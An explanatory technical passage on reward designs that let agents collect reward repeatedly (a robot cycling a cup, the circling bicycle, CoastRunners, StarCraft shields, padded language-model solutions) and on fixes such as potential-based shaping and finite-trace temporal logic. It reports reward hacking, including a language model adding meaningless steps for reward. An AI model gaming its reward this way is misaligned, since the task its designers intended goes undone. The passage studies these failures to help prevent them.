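If success is rare, a designer may reward the agent for getting closer to it. For example, the robot could earn reward for each centimeter the cup moves toward the shelf. If there is no penalty for lowering the cup, the robot can keep earning reward by raising and lowering it without ever putting it on the shelf. A program that counts placements will record none, because the goal condition never becomes true.

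The best-known case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance on a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that the agent sensed the bicycle's lean, the handlebars' position, and how both were changing. It could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

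The circling came when the agent also had to reach a goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes how the agent earned reward for moving toward the goal but rode in small circles and never arrived. The bicycle approaches the goal for part of each lap and moves away for the rest. If the agent loses nothing for moving away, every lap adds to its total reward. The paper calls the available reward infinite, which is true if the episode never ends and rewards aren't discounted. With a discount factor below 1, it is finite but can still be larger than the reward for arriving.

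Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested such a bonus in a controlled experiment. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to reach a goal, passing through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. Arriving earned between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent got there. The bonus for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ was

$$\max(0,\ \Phi(s') - \Phi(s))$$

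Here $\Phi$ is a score that rises as the straight-line distance to the goal falls, starting at $-1$ and reaching 0 at the goal. The agent receives the increase in $\Phi$ as a bonus when it gets closer and no penalty when it moves away. On any path that returns to its starting point, the total increase in $\Phi$ equals the total decrease, so the bonus for one lap is half the sum of the absolute changes in $\Phi$.

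Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate what the agent could earn by moving back and forth between two neighboring squares. Each lap takes six actions, because the agent has to turn twice at each end, and earns at most 0.118. With their discount factor of 0.99, repeating the lap forever is worth at most about $0.118/(1 - 0.99^6) \approx 2.0$, about as much as reaching the goal.

The bonus was meant to help agents learn, but none of the 20 agents trained with it, ten on each version of the grid, learned the task. When these agents always took the action they rated best, nearly every episode contained a loop. Without any bonus, all ten agents learned the wall version and nine of ten learned the lava version.

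The agents collected a bonus of 11.0 to 11.5 in an episode that ran to the limit of 324 steps. Moving back and forth between two neighboring squares would have earned about 6.4 at most, so the agents must have found better loops. They probably made longer trips, which use fewer actions for turning around. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same distance score but also penalized moving away, the total was 2.05 to 2.50. This method is potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps in a loop may still earn reward under this method, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

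The bonus also seems to have made the agents more likely to avoid lava. Early in training, 7.7 percent of episodes with the bonus ended in lava, compared with 22.5 percent without it. Dying stops the bonus, so an agent that collects it repeatedly by looping has a strong incentive to stay alive. A designer who looked only at the number of deaths might have concluded that the bonus was working.

These agents had no memory and saw only the squares near them, so they couldn't tell how much time was left. An agent with a clock could probably earn more by looping for most of the episode and walking to the goal at the end. A test of whether it reached the goal would then count the episode as a success, just as "true at the end" does for the improved version of CYCLE.

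### Sources of reward that refill

In the boat racing game CoastRunners, the agent collects the same rewards repeatedly without undoing anything. OpenAI explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon with three targets and drove in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but the agent still scored more than it could have by finishing the course normally.

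Here the game restores the targets, while in CYCLE the robot has to remove the cup itself. Preventing the robot from removing the cup would stop CYCLE, but no similar limit on the boat would help. The condition for looping also differs, because the boat gets no reward for keeping the targets down and so loses none when they return. That makes $mr$ zero, and a lap forgoes only the reward the boat could have earned elsewhere in the same time. If a lap takes $k$ steps and earns $b$, looping forever is worth about $b/(1-\gamma^k)$, and the boat should leave the lagoon only if the rest of the course is worth more.

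In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw the general lesson that designers have to examine the environment along with the reward. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to make it follow the path only if the items don't reappear.

Their collection also includes a case between the boat and the cup, from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents stopped finishing off Protoss units when they had the chance, and instead let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

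The shields recover on their own, but only if the agents hold back, much as the robot has to take the cup down before it can place it again. One could also say that the designers rewarded progress but didn't penalize lost ground, since the agents lose no reward when a shield regrows. The causes can overlap, and a designer may have more than one way to fix the same loop. Samvelyan gives no figures for how often the agents did this or how much they gained.

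The loop is simpler in NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, which raised their score but brought them no closer to winning. Each kill was a new event, so the rule didn't count the same result twice. Agents could keep collecting reward because the game kept producing monsters.

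Designers should sometimes reward an agent again when a source of reward refills. If customers keep buying cups, a robot that restocks the shelf does something useful each time, and rewarding only the first cup would produce a robot that stops after one. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race, so hitting the same target again was worth nothing to them.

A rule that rewards each result only once can also fail if it treats trivial differences as new results. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played Pokémon Red and earned a reward for every screen that differed enough from all the screens it had seen before. The agent left the first room quickly but stayed in the starting town, near animated water, flowers and walking characters whose movements kept producing screens that the program counted as new. Whidden, who built the agent, raised the difference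 required for a reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

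## Reward rules that stop repeated payment

A designer who wants the cup to end up on the shelf can end the episode at success, reward only the first placement, penalize removals, base the reward on the final state, or reward every step the cup spends on the shelf. Under all five of these simple rules, CYCLE earns no more reward than HOLD. The rules differ in how they treat UNDO and LATE, what the robot has to remember, and how soon it gets feedback that it has succeeded.

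In the formulas below, $g_t$ is 1 if the cup is on the shelf after step $t$ and 0 if it isn't, and $R_t$ is the reward for step $t$. Returns are undiscounted unless the text gives a discount factor.

### End the episode at success

The robot earns 1 when the cup reaches the shelf, and the episode ends there:

$$R_t = g_t, \quad \text{with termination at the first step where } g_t = 1$$

HOLD, UNDO and CYCLE become the same one-step episode, and each earns 1. LATE also earns 1 without discounting, or $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot needs no memory, because the episode ends when it succeeds.

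*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) describes Navigate, one of the MineRL training tasks in the game Minecraft. The agent earns 100 for reaching a target location, which ends the episode, so it can't earn the reward again in that episode. In another MineRL task, Treechop, the agent earns 1 for each unit of wood, but the episode ends at 64 units, which limits how often it can earn the reward.

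Because this rule ends the episode at success, the robot gets no training data on what happens afterwards. It may let go of the cup at the very edge of the shelf, since a fall after the last step doesn't reduce its reward. Requiring the cup to stay on the shelf briefly before the episode ends would help, but not in a task where the robot has other work to do afterwards.

Ending the episode can also discourage success if the robot earns other rewards along the way. Suppose it earns 0.2 for each step on which it holds the cup near the shelf, and 1 for placing it. A robot that can hold the cup there from the start would wait until step 10 to place it, because waiting earns 2.8 and placing it immediately earns 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer trajectories or delayed termination.

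### Pay only the first achievement

If the episode has to continue, the designer can pay for the first placement and ignore the rest:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_t = 1 \text{ and } g_k = 0 \text{ for all } k < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without discounting, all four trajectories earn 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, only LATE earns less, again 0.39. The rule needs to record whether the cup has already been on the shelf, which takes one bit of memory that a reward machine can store. The robot should be able to observe this bit too. Otherwise the same placement sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, and the robot can't tell the two cases apart from its observations.

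Under this rule, CYCLE earns nothing extra, but HOLD and UNDO earn the same reward. Any small extra incentive can then determine which of the two the robot chooses, such as the side-effect penalty that led Krakovna and colleagues' agent to put the vase back on the conveyor belt. The rule is also sensitive to sensor errors. If the camera wrongly reports the cup on the shelf for a single step, the robot collects the whole reward and gains nothing more by actually placing the cup there.

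Many game environments reward each achievement only once. Crafter, a game built for testing agents, defines 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). The reward also includes a component that depends on the agent's health, but this affects only the first decimal of the return, so rounding the return up gives the number of achievements unlocked.

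Rewarding each achievement only once per episode suits Crafter's purpose, which is to measure how many different things an agent can do. Collecting wood for the hundredth time shows no new ability. The count restarts each episode, so the agent still gets a reward for practicing what it has learned.

The rule fits MineRL's main task less well. In ObtainDiamond, the agent must gather materials and craft a sequence of tools before it can mine a diamond. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent earns 1 for the first subtask, and the reward doubles with each later subtask, except that the diamond is worth four times the subtask before it. The agent earns each reward only the first time it completes the subtask.

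But *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an agent for this competition, points out that an agent must collect enough basic items to craft all its tools, yet earns nothing for obtaining the same item again. After the first log, the agent gets no immediate sign that a second one is useful.

Researchers have tried two alternatives. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes a "Dense" version of the environment that rewards every receipt of an item. This encourages the agent to collect more logs, but also to keep collecting easy-to-get items after it has enough. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) instead uses a rule that rewards each needed item until the agent has the required amount. This rule seems the best of the three for ObtainDiamond, though it requires a counter for every item and a designer who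 knows the recipes.

### Charge for undoing

None of these once-only rules gives the agent a reason to keep what it has. The simplest way to add one is to take the reward back when the result disappears:

$$R_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

The robot earns 1 for placing the cup, loses 1 for removing it, and gets 0 when nothing changes. The only memory needed to calculate the reward is the cup's previous position. HOLD and LATE earn 1, while UNDO and CYCLE earn 0.

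It is easy to prove that the return depends only on the first and last states. The sum of the rewards is

$$(g_1 - g_0) + (g_2 - g_1) + \dots + (g_T - g_{T-1}) = g_T - g_0$$

The return is a telescoping sum, in which every value between $g_0$ and $g_T$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The cup is not on the shelf at the start, so $g_0 = 0$ and the return is $g_T$. However often the robot moves the cup, it earns 1 if the cup is on the shelf at the end and 0 if it isn't.

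Charging the robot for each removal also corrects for sensor errors. If the camera wrongly reports the cup on the shelf for one step, the robot earns 1 and then loses it. The designer also no longer has to worry about how fast the robot can put the cup back. A charge of $c$ for each removal lowers the gain from a do-undo cycle from $b - mr$ to $b - c - mr$. If the charge is at least as large as the bonus, the gain is zero or negative however many steps $m$ the shelf stays empty.

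Discounting stops the gain and the loss from cancelling because it shrinks the later loss. In UNDO, the robot gains 1 for putting the cup on the shelf at step 1 and loses 1 for taking it down at step 2, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. CYCLE earns 0.34. A robot that places the cup at step 1 and removes it at step 10 earns 0.61, more than LATE's 0.39, even though it leaves the shelf empty.

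Rearranging the discounted sum shows where the extra reward comes from:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(g_t - g_{t-1}) = \gamma^{T-1} g_T - g_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} g_t$$

The last term is a reward of $1 - \gamma$ for every earlier step that the cup spends on the shelf. Discounting therefore turns a penalty for undoing into a mixture of rewarding the last state and rewarding each step.

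HOLD still earns the most, so the extra reward is harmless as long as the robot can leave the cup on the shelf. It can cause harm when something else requires the robot to move the cup. For example, if the robot has to deliver the cup to the sink by the end of its shift, it earns extra reward by putting the cup on the shelf first, even though this doesn't help with the delivery.

A discount factor close to 1 reduces the problem. An episode earns at least $\gamma^{T-1}$ if it ends with the cup on the shelf, and at most $1 - \gamma^{T-1}$ if it ends with the cup off it. Episodes that end with the cup on the shelf therefore always earn more than those that don't whenever $\gamma^{T-1}$ is above one half. This requires a discount factor above 0.926 for ten steps and above 0.9993 for a thousand.

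Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that careless use of progress rewards can make a robot prefer intermediate steps with high reward to finishing the task. They call this a "semantic trap".

Subtracting 1 for every removal also penalizes the robot when a customer takes the cup, so the robot has the same reason to guard the shelf as it does under "true at the end". The designer could penalize only the robot's own removals, but the reward program would then have to detect who moved the cup. The robot would also earn 1 each time it replaced a cup that a customer took. That is sensible in a shop, unless the robot can persuade people to take cups they don't want.

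### Pay on the last state

The designer can also skip the running account and check the shelf once:

$$R_T = g_T, \quad R_t = 0 \text{ for } t < T$$

HOLD and LATE earn 1, and UNDO and CYCLE earn 0. This reward implements "true at the end", and discounting doesn't change the ranking because the reward always comes at step 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, HOLD and LATE both earn 0.39, so discounting gives the robot no reason to hurry. A designer who prefers HOLD must add another reward for it. The robot also needs to know which step it is on to tell when the cup has to be in place.

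The main difficulty is that the reward is sparse, meaning the agent rarely receives any. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate how much training this can waste. They train language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged database. The agent attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the agent learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts per group, this happens to 66 percent of groups when each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and to 92 percent when the chance is 1 percent.

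### Pay each step in the goal

At the other extreme, the designer can pay all the time:

$$R_t = g_t$$

This is the per-step reward from the earlier comparison. It gives HOLD a total of 10, CYCLE 5, and UNDO and LATE 1 each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 6.51, 3.43, 1 and 0.39, respectively. The robot needs no memory and gets feedback at every step after it places the cup.

The rule suits a cup that someone might want at any moment, but not one that matters only at the end, since it ranks CYCLE above LATE. It also gives the robot the strongest incentive to guard the shelf. If a customer takes the cup at step 3 and keeps it, and there is no other cup to put there, the robot loses eight payments. Under the charge for undoing, it loses one.

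### Potential-based shaping

The penalty for undoing an achievement gives quick feedback and, without discounting, the right total reward. A version that still cancels the original reward when $\gamma$ is less than 1 would be useful.

UNDO earns 0.1 because the loss comes one step after the gain and so counts for only 0.9. Paying 0.9 for a placement instead of 1 corrects this, because $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. But if the cup stays up for several steps before the robot removes it, the loss shrinks further, so the robot must also pay a little for each step of delay. One formula does both:

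$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\Phi$ is the potential, a score the designer gives to each state. If $\Phi$ is 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot earns 0.9 for placing the cup, loses 0.1 for each further step the cup stays there, and loses 1 for removing it. Waiting with the cup off the shelf earns 0.

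The discounted total telescopes just as the undiscounted differences did:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

UNDO and CYCLE end with the cup off the shelf and earn exactly 0. HOLD and LATE both earn $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. HOLD gets its 0.9 early and then loses 0.1 per step, while LATE gets 0.9 at step 10, which discounting reduces to about 0.35. Taking the cup down loses ten times as much as leaving it up for one step, so the small losses in HOLD are not a reason to remove it.

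Shaping is extra reward that guides an agent toward the task's own reward. The formula comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that adding a potential difference of this kind to the task reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, apart from exceptions such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

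The proof for a task that never ends follows from the telescoping sum. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so adding it to their returns cannot change which policy is best. A bad potential can slow learning, but it cannot give looping an advantage over other policies.

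The theorem doesn't promise faster learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites Wiewiora's result that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimated returns, potential-based shaping has the same effect on behavior as using the potential as the table's initial values. A good potential therefore makes the initial estimates roughly right, but a bad one adds errors that the learner must correct. This equivalence isn't exact for agents built from neural networks. In theory, adding a constant to every potential should make no difference, but Müller and Kudenko found that it measurably improved learning in such agents.

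### Why the potential must end at zero

The cup episode has a last step, so $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this leftover term can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two terminal states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent earns $100 + 10\gamma$ for the first and $1{,}000\gamma$ for the second, so it prefers the unrewarded state whenever $\gamma$ is above $10/99$.

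The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so any potential it added would remain in the total reward.

Grześ shows that setting the last shaping reward to zero, instead of the last potential, only moves the problem back by one step. He had suggested this change himself in earlier work. In the cup example, the shaping total would be $\gamma^{9}\Phi(s_9)$, so the robot would be rewarded for where the cup was after step 9 and could remove it at step 10 without penalty. CYCLE would earn 0.39, the same as HOLD, and LATE would earn nothing.

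*AtomicRL* (2026), a method for training robots on long tasks, sets the shaping reward to zero on final transitions, including timeouts. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this version of shaping, though the practical effect may be small because the robot also earns a separate task reward and the weight of the shaping reward changes over training.

Grześ applies the condition to every state where a run stops, including when a time limit stops it. For tasks that have no time limit of their own, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the algorithm keep estimating future reward past the cut-off. An algorithm that does this shouldn't need the condition at the cut-off, because its estimate already includes the later subtraction.

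Setting the final potential to zero means that HOLD loses its built-up potential of 1 at step 10, and its total falls from 0.35 to 0. LATE gets nothing for its placement. All four trajectories earn 0, and so does a robot that never moves. Shaping that satisfies the theorem therefore cannot define the task by itself. The designer has to add a task reward, for example 1 for having the cup on the shelf at the end. The combined returns are then the same as under the last-state rule, but the robot gets a reward as soon as it places the cup.

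Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee that reward shaping preserves the optimal policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that rewards only reaching a goal. If the final potential is zero, every finite trajectory that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. The method therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end of the episode to speed up learning.

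Hu and colleagues make the same choice for their language-model agents. A program compares the agent's files with the known correct intermediate results after every turn and computes a progress score $\Phi$ from 0 to 1, which falls if the agent destroys finished work. The agent's total reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

The first term of the reward is 1 if the agent submits correct work and 0 otherwise. The second is 0.25 times the undiscounted sum of all changes in progress. An agent that completes a stage, ruins it and completes it again earns no more than one that completes it once. In one group of eight attempts, all eight would have scored zero without the progress term. With it, the scores differ, and the highest went to an agent that built the complete database but never submitted it.

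Any attempt that passes earns 1.25 and any that fails earns at most 0.25, so a failed attempt always earns less than a successful one. But an agent that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. An agent that always makes 80 percent progress without passing earns 0.2 on average, while one that passes a tenth of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.125. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal can happen. It is probably acceptable for most long tasks, because rewarding progress gives the agent a signal it can learn from.

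### Bounded step rewards for language models

Gao and colleagues faced a related problem when their model earned reward by adding meaningless steps to its solutions. Their two remedies limit the total of the step rewards. Let $r_k$ be the process reward model's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. The "Clip" rule replaces it with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. A good step earns 0 and a poor one loses something, so the model can never gain by adding steps. The "Delta" rule pays the difference between neighboring scores, $r_k - r_{k+1}$, for every step up to $K-2$. Step $K-1$ earns $r_{K-1}$, and the last step earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. The sum telescopes to $r_1$, however many steps the model writes.

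This subtraction runs in the opposite direction from the charge for undoing, where the last state determines the total. It is meant to make each step's score count once. From any step $k$ before the last, the remaining step rewards add up to $r_k$, so the model has a reason to make that step good and cannot increase the sum with what it writes later.

In Gao and colleagues' tests on MATH, the model solved 30.30 percent of the problems after training with Clip, 30.68 percent with Delta and 31.44 percent with both. The two rules clearly prevent the collapse that the unmodified step rewards had caused. There is much weaker evidence that the step rewards then improve the model, since the best result is 0.86 percentage points above the 30.58 percent it reached when trained without them.

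*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller to choose a language model's next operation. It derives the shaping formula with a final potential of zero, but its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the quality of the final result. It warns that directly rewarding operations such as checking or revising an answer may encourage unnecessary steps.

### Learned rewards that fall when progress is lost

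A robot in a kitchen usually has no database to check its work against, so many researchers train a model to estimate progress from video and use the estimate as a reward. They usually train it on successful demonstrations, labeling each frame by how far through the video it comes. Because these labels only increase during a video, a model trained only on such demonstrations may keep raising its estimate after the robot drops a cup.

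*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) solves this by playing parts of the videos backwards. The program plays a demonstration of $T$ frames forward to a chosen frame $i$, then adds some of the earlier frames in reverse order. The labels rise to $i/T$ and then fall. A video of a robot grasping a cup now appears to show the robot grasping the cup and then letting it go.

In a test of the effect, the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at simulated tasks it had not seen in training. The correlation with the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. The model also provided the reward for training a real two-armed robot, where it helped raise average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent in about an hour.

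A designer with a good progress estimate still has to choose how to turn it into reward. ReWiND rewards the estimated progress at every step, adds a bonus for success and ends the episode when the robot succeeds. Unless the bonus is large enough, a robot that hovers just short of success could in principle collect more reward than one that finishes. The robot's improvement suggests that this incentive did not dominate in practice, but rewarding changes in progress would remove it.

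Rewound videos cannot show failures that never occurred in the demonstrations, as Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward*. For example, reversing a video of a gripper lifting a cup shows the gripper carrying the cup back to the table, but a real cup can slip and fall. Nie and colleagues therefore collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots and marked where progress stalled, declined or recovered.

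They use almost the same example as the one here, a robot moving a cup from a table to a shelf. If the cup slips and falls back onto the table, nobody can say exactly how much progress the robot has kept, but it is clearly less than just before the drop. Their training penalizes the model unless its progress estimate after the drop is lower, by some margin, than its estimates before the drop and after the robot recovers the cup. Normal demonstrations set the overall scale of the estimates.

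The robot then earns $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$ on top of the task reward, where $p_t$ is the estimated progress, with a potential of zero in terminal states as Grześ requires. After 30 minutes of training on three real insertion tasks, average success was 60.0 percent, compared with 37.8 percent with Robometer, a competing progress model, and 23.3 percent with only a reward for success. Robometer's estimates can also fall. *Robometer* (2026) shows them falling sharply after a robot drops or spills something, and uses this to detect failure early.

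The estimate also shouldn't rise merely because the robot is busy. *Grana* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot loses a screw it was about to insert. The robot then spends about 19 seconds picking up a drill, bringing it to the empty hole, putting it back and reaching for the screw again. During this time, the training target keeps the credit for the six finished subtasks out of nine but sets progress on the seventh to zero. It reaches seven ninths only when the screw is in.

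The choice of scale can make repeated reward possible again. In Robo-Dopamine, the model learns to predict gains as a share of the distance still to go and losses as a share of the distance already covered. Going from 50 to 75 percent progress is a gain of 0.5 on this scale, but going back is a loss of only 0.33. Using these numbers directly as rewards would therefore reward the robot for going back and forth. Tan and colleagues convert them to ordinary progress before using them for potential-based shaping.

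When lost progress is penalized, a robot that drops an object just before finishing loses most of its potential at once. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that this sudden loss can make training unstable. Its method adds a second potential that depends on which milestones the robot has reached, so one slip doesn't erase every sign of progress. The designer still has to make sure that the task reward, not the milestones, defines success.

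Researchers' tests of these models don't always show whether they can detect reversals. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that putting frames in the right order, predicting progress accurately, detecting success and training a good policy are different properties. A model that scores well on smooth demonstrations may still fail to detect a dropped cup, so a designer who relies on drops in predicted progress should test the model on recordings in which something goes wrong.

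### The rules compared

Each cell gives the return without discounting and then with $\gamma = 0.9$. The rows for shaping leave out any task reward.

| Rule | What it must remember | HOLD | UNDO | CYCLE | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at success | nothing | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 0.39 |
| Pay only the first achievement | whether $g$ has been true | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 0.39 |
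| Charge for undoing | the previous value of $g$ | 1; 1 | 0; 0.10 | 0; 0.34 | 1; 0.39 |
| Pay on the last state | the step number | 1; 0.39 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0.39 |
| Pay each step in the goal | nothing | 10; 6.51 | 1; 1 | 5; 3.43 | 1; 0.39 |
| Potential-based shaping, final potential kept | the previous potential | 1; 0.35 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0.35 |
| Potential-based shaping, final potential zero | the previous potential and the step number | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

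## Stating in temporal logic that a goal must stay true

Each of these reward rules favors some patterns of placing and removing the cup over others. A designer can also start with the desired pattern, write it as a formula, and have software check each episode against the formula or build the reward from it. The usual language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs. LTL has standard formulas for "the goal stays true from some time on" and "the goal becomes true again and again". Both are defined for runs that never end, but in an episode with a last step they mean the same thing.

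### The operators and four short formulas

An LTL formula combines statements such as $g$ using "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if, then" ($\rightarrow$), along with operators that refer to time:

- $\mathsf{X}g$ ("next"): $g$ is true at the next step.
- $\mathsf{F}g$ ("eventually"): $g$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}g$ ("always"): $g$ is true now and at every later step.
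- $h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ ("until"): $g$ is true now or at some later step, and $h$ is true at every step before that.

(The letters are unrelated to the return $G$ and the shaping reward $F$.) For example, if $h$ is "the robot is holding the cup", $h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ requires the robot to hold the cup until it is on the shelf. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. In the cup example, the trace is the list of values of $g$ after steps 1 to 10, excluding the start state.

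*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes three classic control tasks this way. Balancing a pole on a cart is $\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$, driving a car to a goal is $\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal}$, and swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there is $\mathsf{FG}\,\text{up}$. The pendulum task is the most like the cup example, because the agent has to reach a state and then stay in it.

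The table shows which trajectories satisfy the four shortest formulas. In the endless versions, the cup stays on the shelf after step 10 in HOLD and LATE, stays off it in UNDO, and keeps alternating between on and off in CYCLE.

| Formula | Meaning | Satisfied on endless runs by | Satisfied in ten steps by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{F}g$ | $g$ is true at some step | all four | all four |
| $\mathsf{G}g$ | $g$ is true at every step | HOLD | HOLD |
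| $\mathsf{GF}g$ (recurrence) | at every step, $g$ is true then or later | HOLD, CYCLE, LATE | HOLD, LATE |
| $\mathsf{FG}g$ (persistence) | from some step on, $g$ is always true | HOLD, LATE | HOLD, LATE |

A robot that cycles forever satisfies $\mathsf{GF}g$, because it will always put the cup up again, but not $\mathsf{FG}g$, because it will always take the cup down again. On endless runs, the two formulas therefore distinguish a robot that leaves the cup up from one that repeatedly takes it down and puts it back, but they don't distinguish them in ten steps.

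### Why the two formulas mean the same on a finite trace

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTLf, the version of LTL for traces that have a last step. LTLf uses the same operators as LTL, but they refer only to steps up to the last one. At the last step, $\mathsf{X}g$ is false because no step follows.

They point out that $\mathsf{GF}g$ and $\mathsf{FG}g$ both mean only that $g$ is true at the last step. If $\mathsf{GF}g$ is true, then $\mathsf{F}g$ is true at every step, including the last. Nothing comes after the last step, so $g$ must be true there. Conversely, if $g$ is true at the last step, then from every step $g$ is true now or later, so $\mathsf{GF}g$ is true.

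If $\mathsf{FG}g$ holds, then $g$ is true from some step to the end, so it is true at the last step. Conversely, if $g$ is true at the last step, then it is true from that step to the end, so $\mathsf{FG}g$ holds.

A designer who writes $\mathsf{FG}g$ to stop the robot from undoing its work therefore only requires $g$ to be true at the end. LATE passes even though the cup is on the shelf for only one step. CYCLE fails only because the tenth step is a removal. In a nine-step episode, it would end with a placement and pass. The improved version of CYCLE, which skips the last removal, passes with ten steps.

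The same thing happens to formulas about many objects. In *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) give the example of a rule that, for each reviewer, there is a moment after which every submission they review is eventually evaluated. On a finite trace, this rule becomes a deadline at the last step.

Other formulas become impossible to satisfy. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014), give one that works for the cup if $a$ means "the cup is on the shelf" and $b$ means "the cup is in the sink":

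$$\mathsf{F}a \wedge \mathsf{G}(a \rightarrow \mathsf{F}b) \wedge \mathsf{G}(b \rightarrow \mathsf{F}a) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\neg a \vee \neg b)$$

A formula might require that the cup reach the shelf, that every visit to the shelf be followed by a later visit to the sink and vice versa, and that the cup never be in both places at once. On an endless run, the robot can satisfy this formula by carrying the cup back and forth forever. In an episode that ends, no behavior can satisfy it, because the last visit always requires another. A robot rewarded only for satisfying the formula would never receive a reward. Software can detect such contradictions before training starts.

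### Formulas that rule out undoing

De Giacomo and Vardi note that "eventually" and "always" can still be combined usefully on finite traces if another connective stands between them. To forbid removals, the designer can write

$$\mathsf{F}g \wedge \mathsf{G}(g \rightarrow \mathsf{G}g)$$

The first part rules out a robot that never touches the cup, and the second requires $g$ to stay true to the end once it is true. Together they require $g$ to hold from its first achievement onward, which CYCLE fails to do with either nine or ten steps. The formula $\neg g\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathsf{G}g$ is equivalent.

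If the cup must be on the shelf by step 3, the designer can replace $\mathsf{F}g$ with $g \vee \mathsf{X}g \vee \mathsf{XX}g$, and LATE then fails too.

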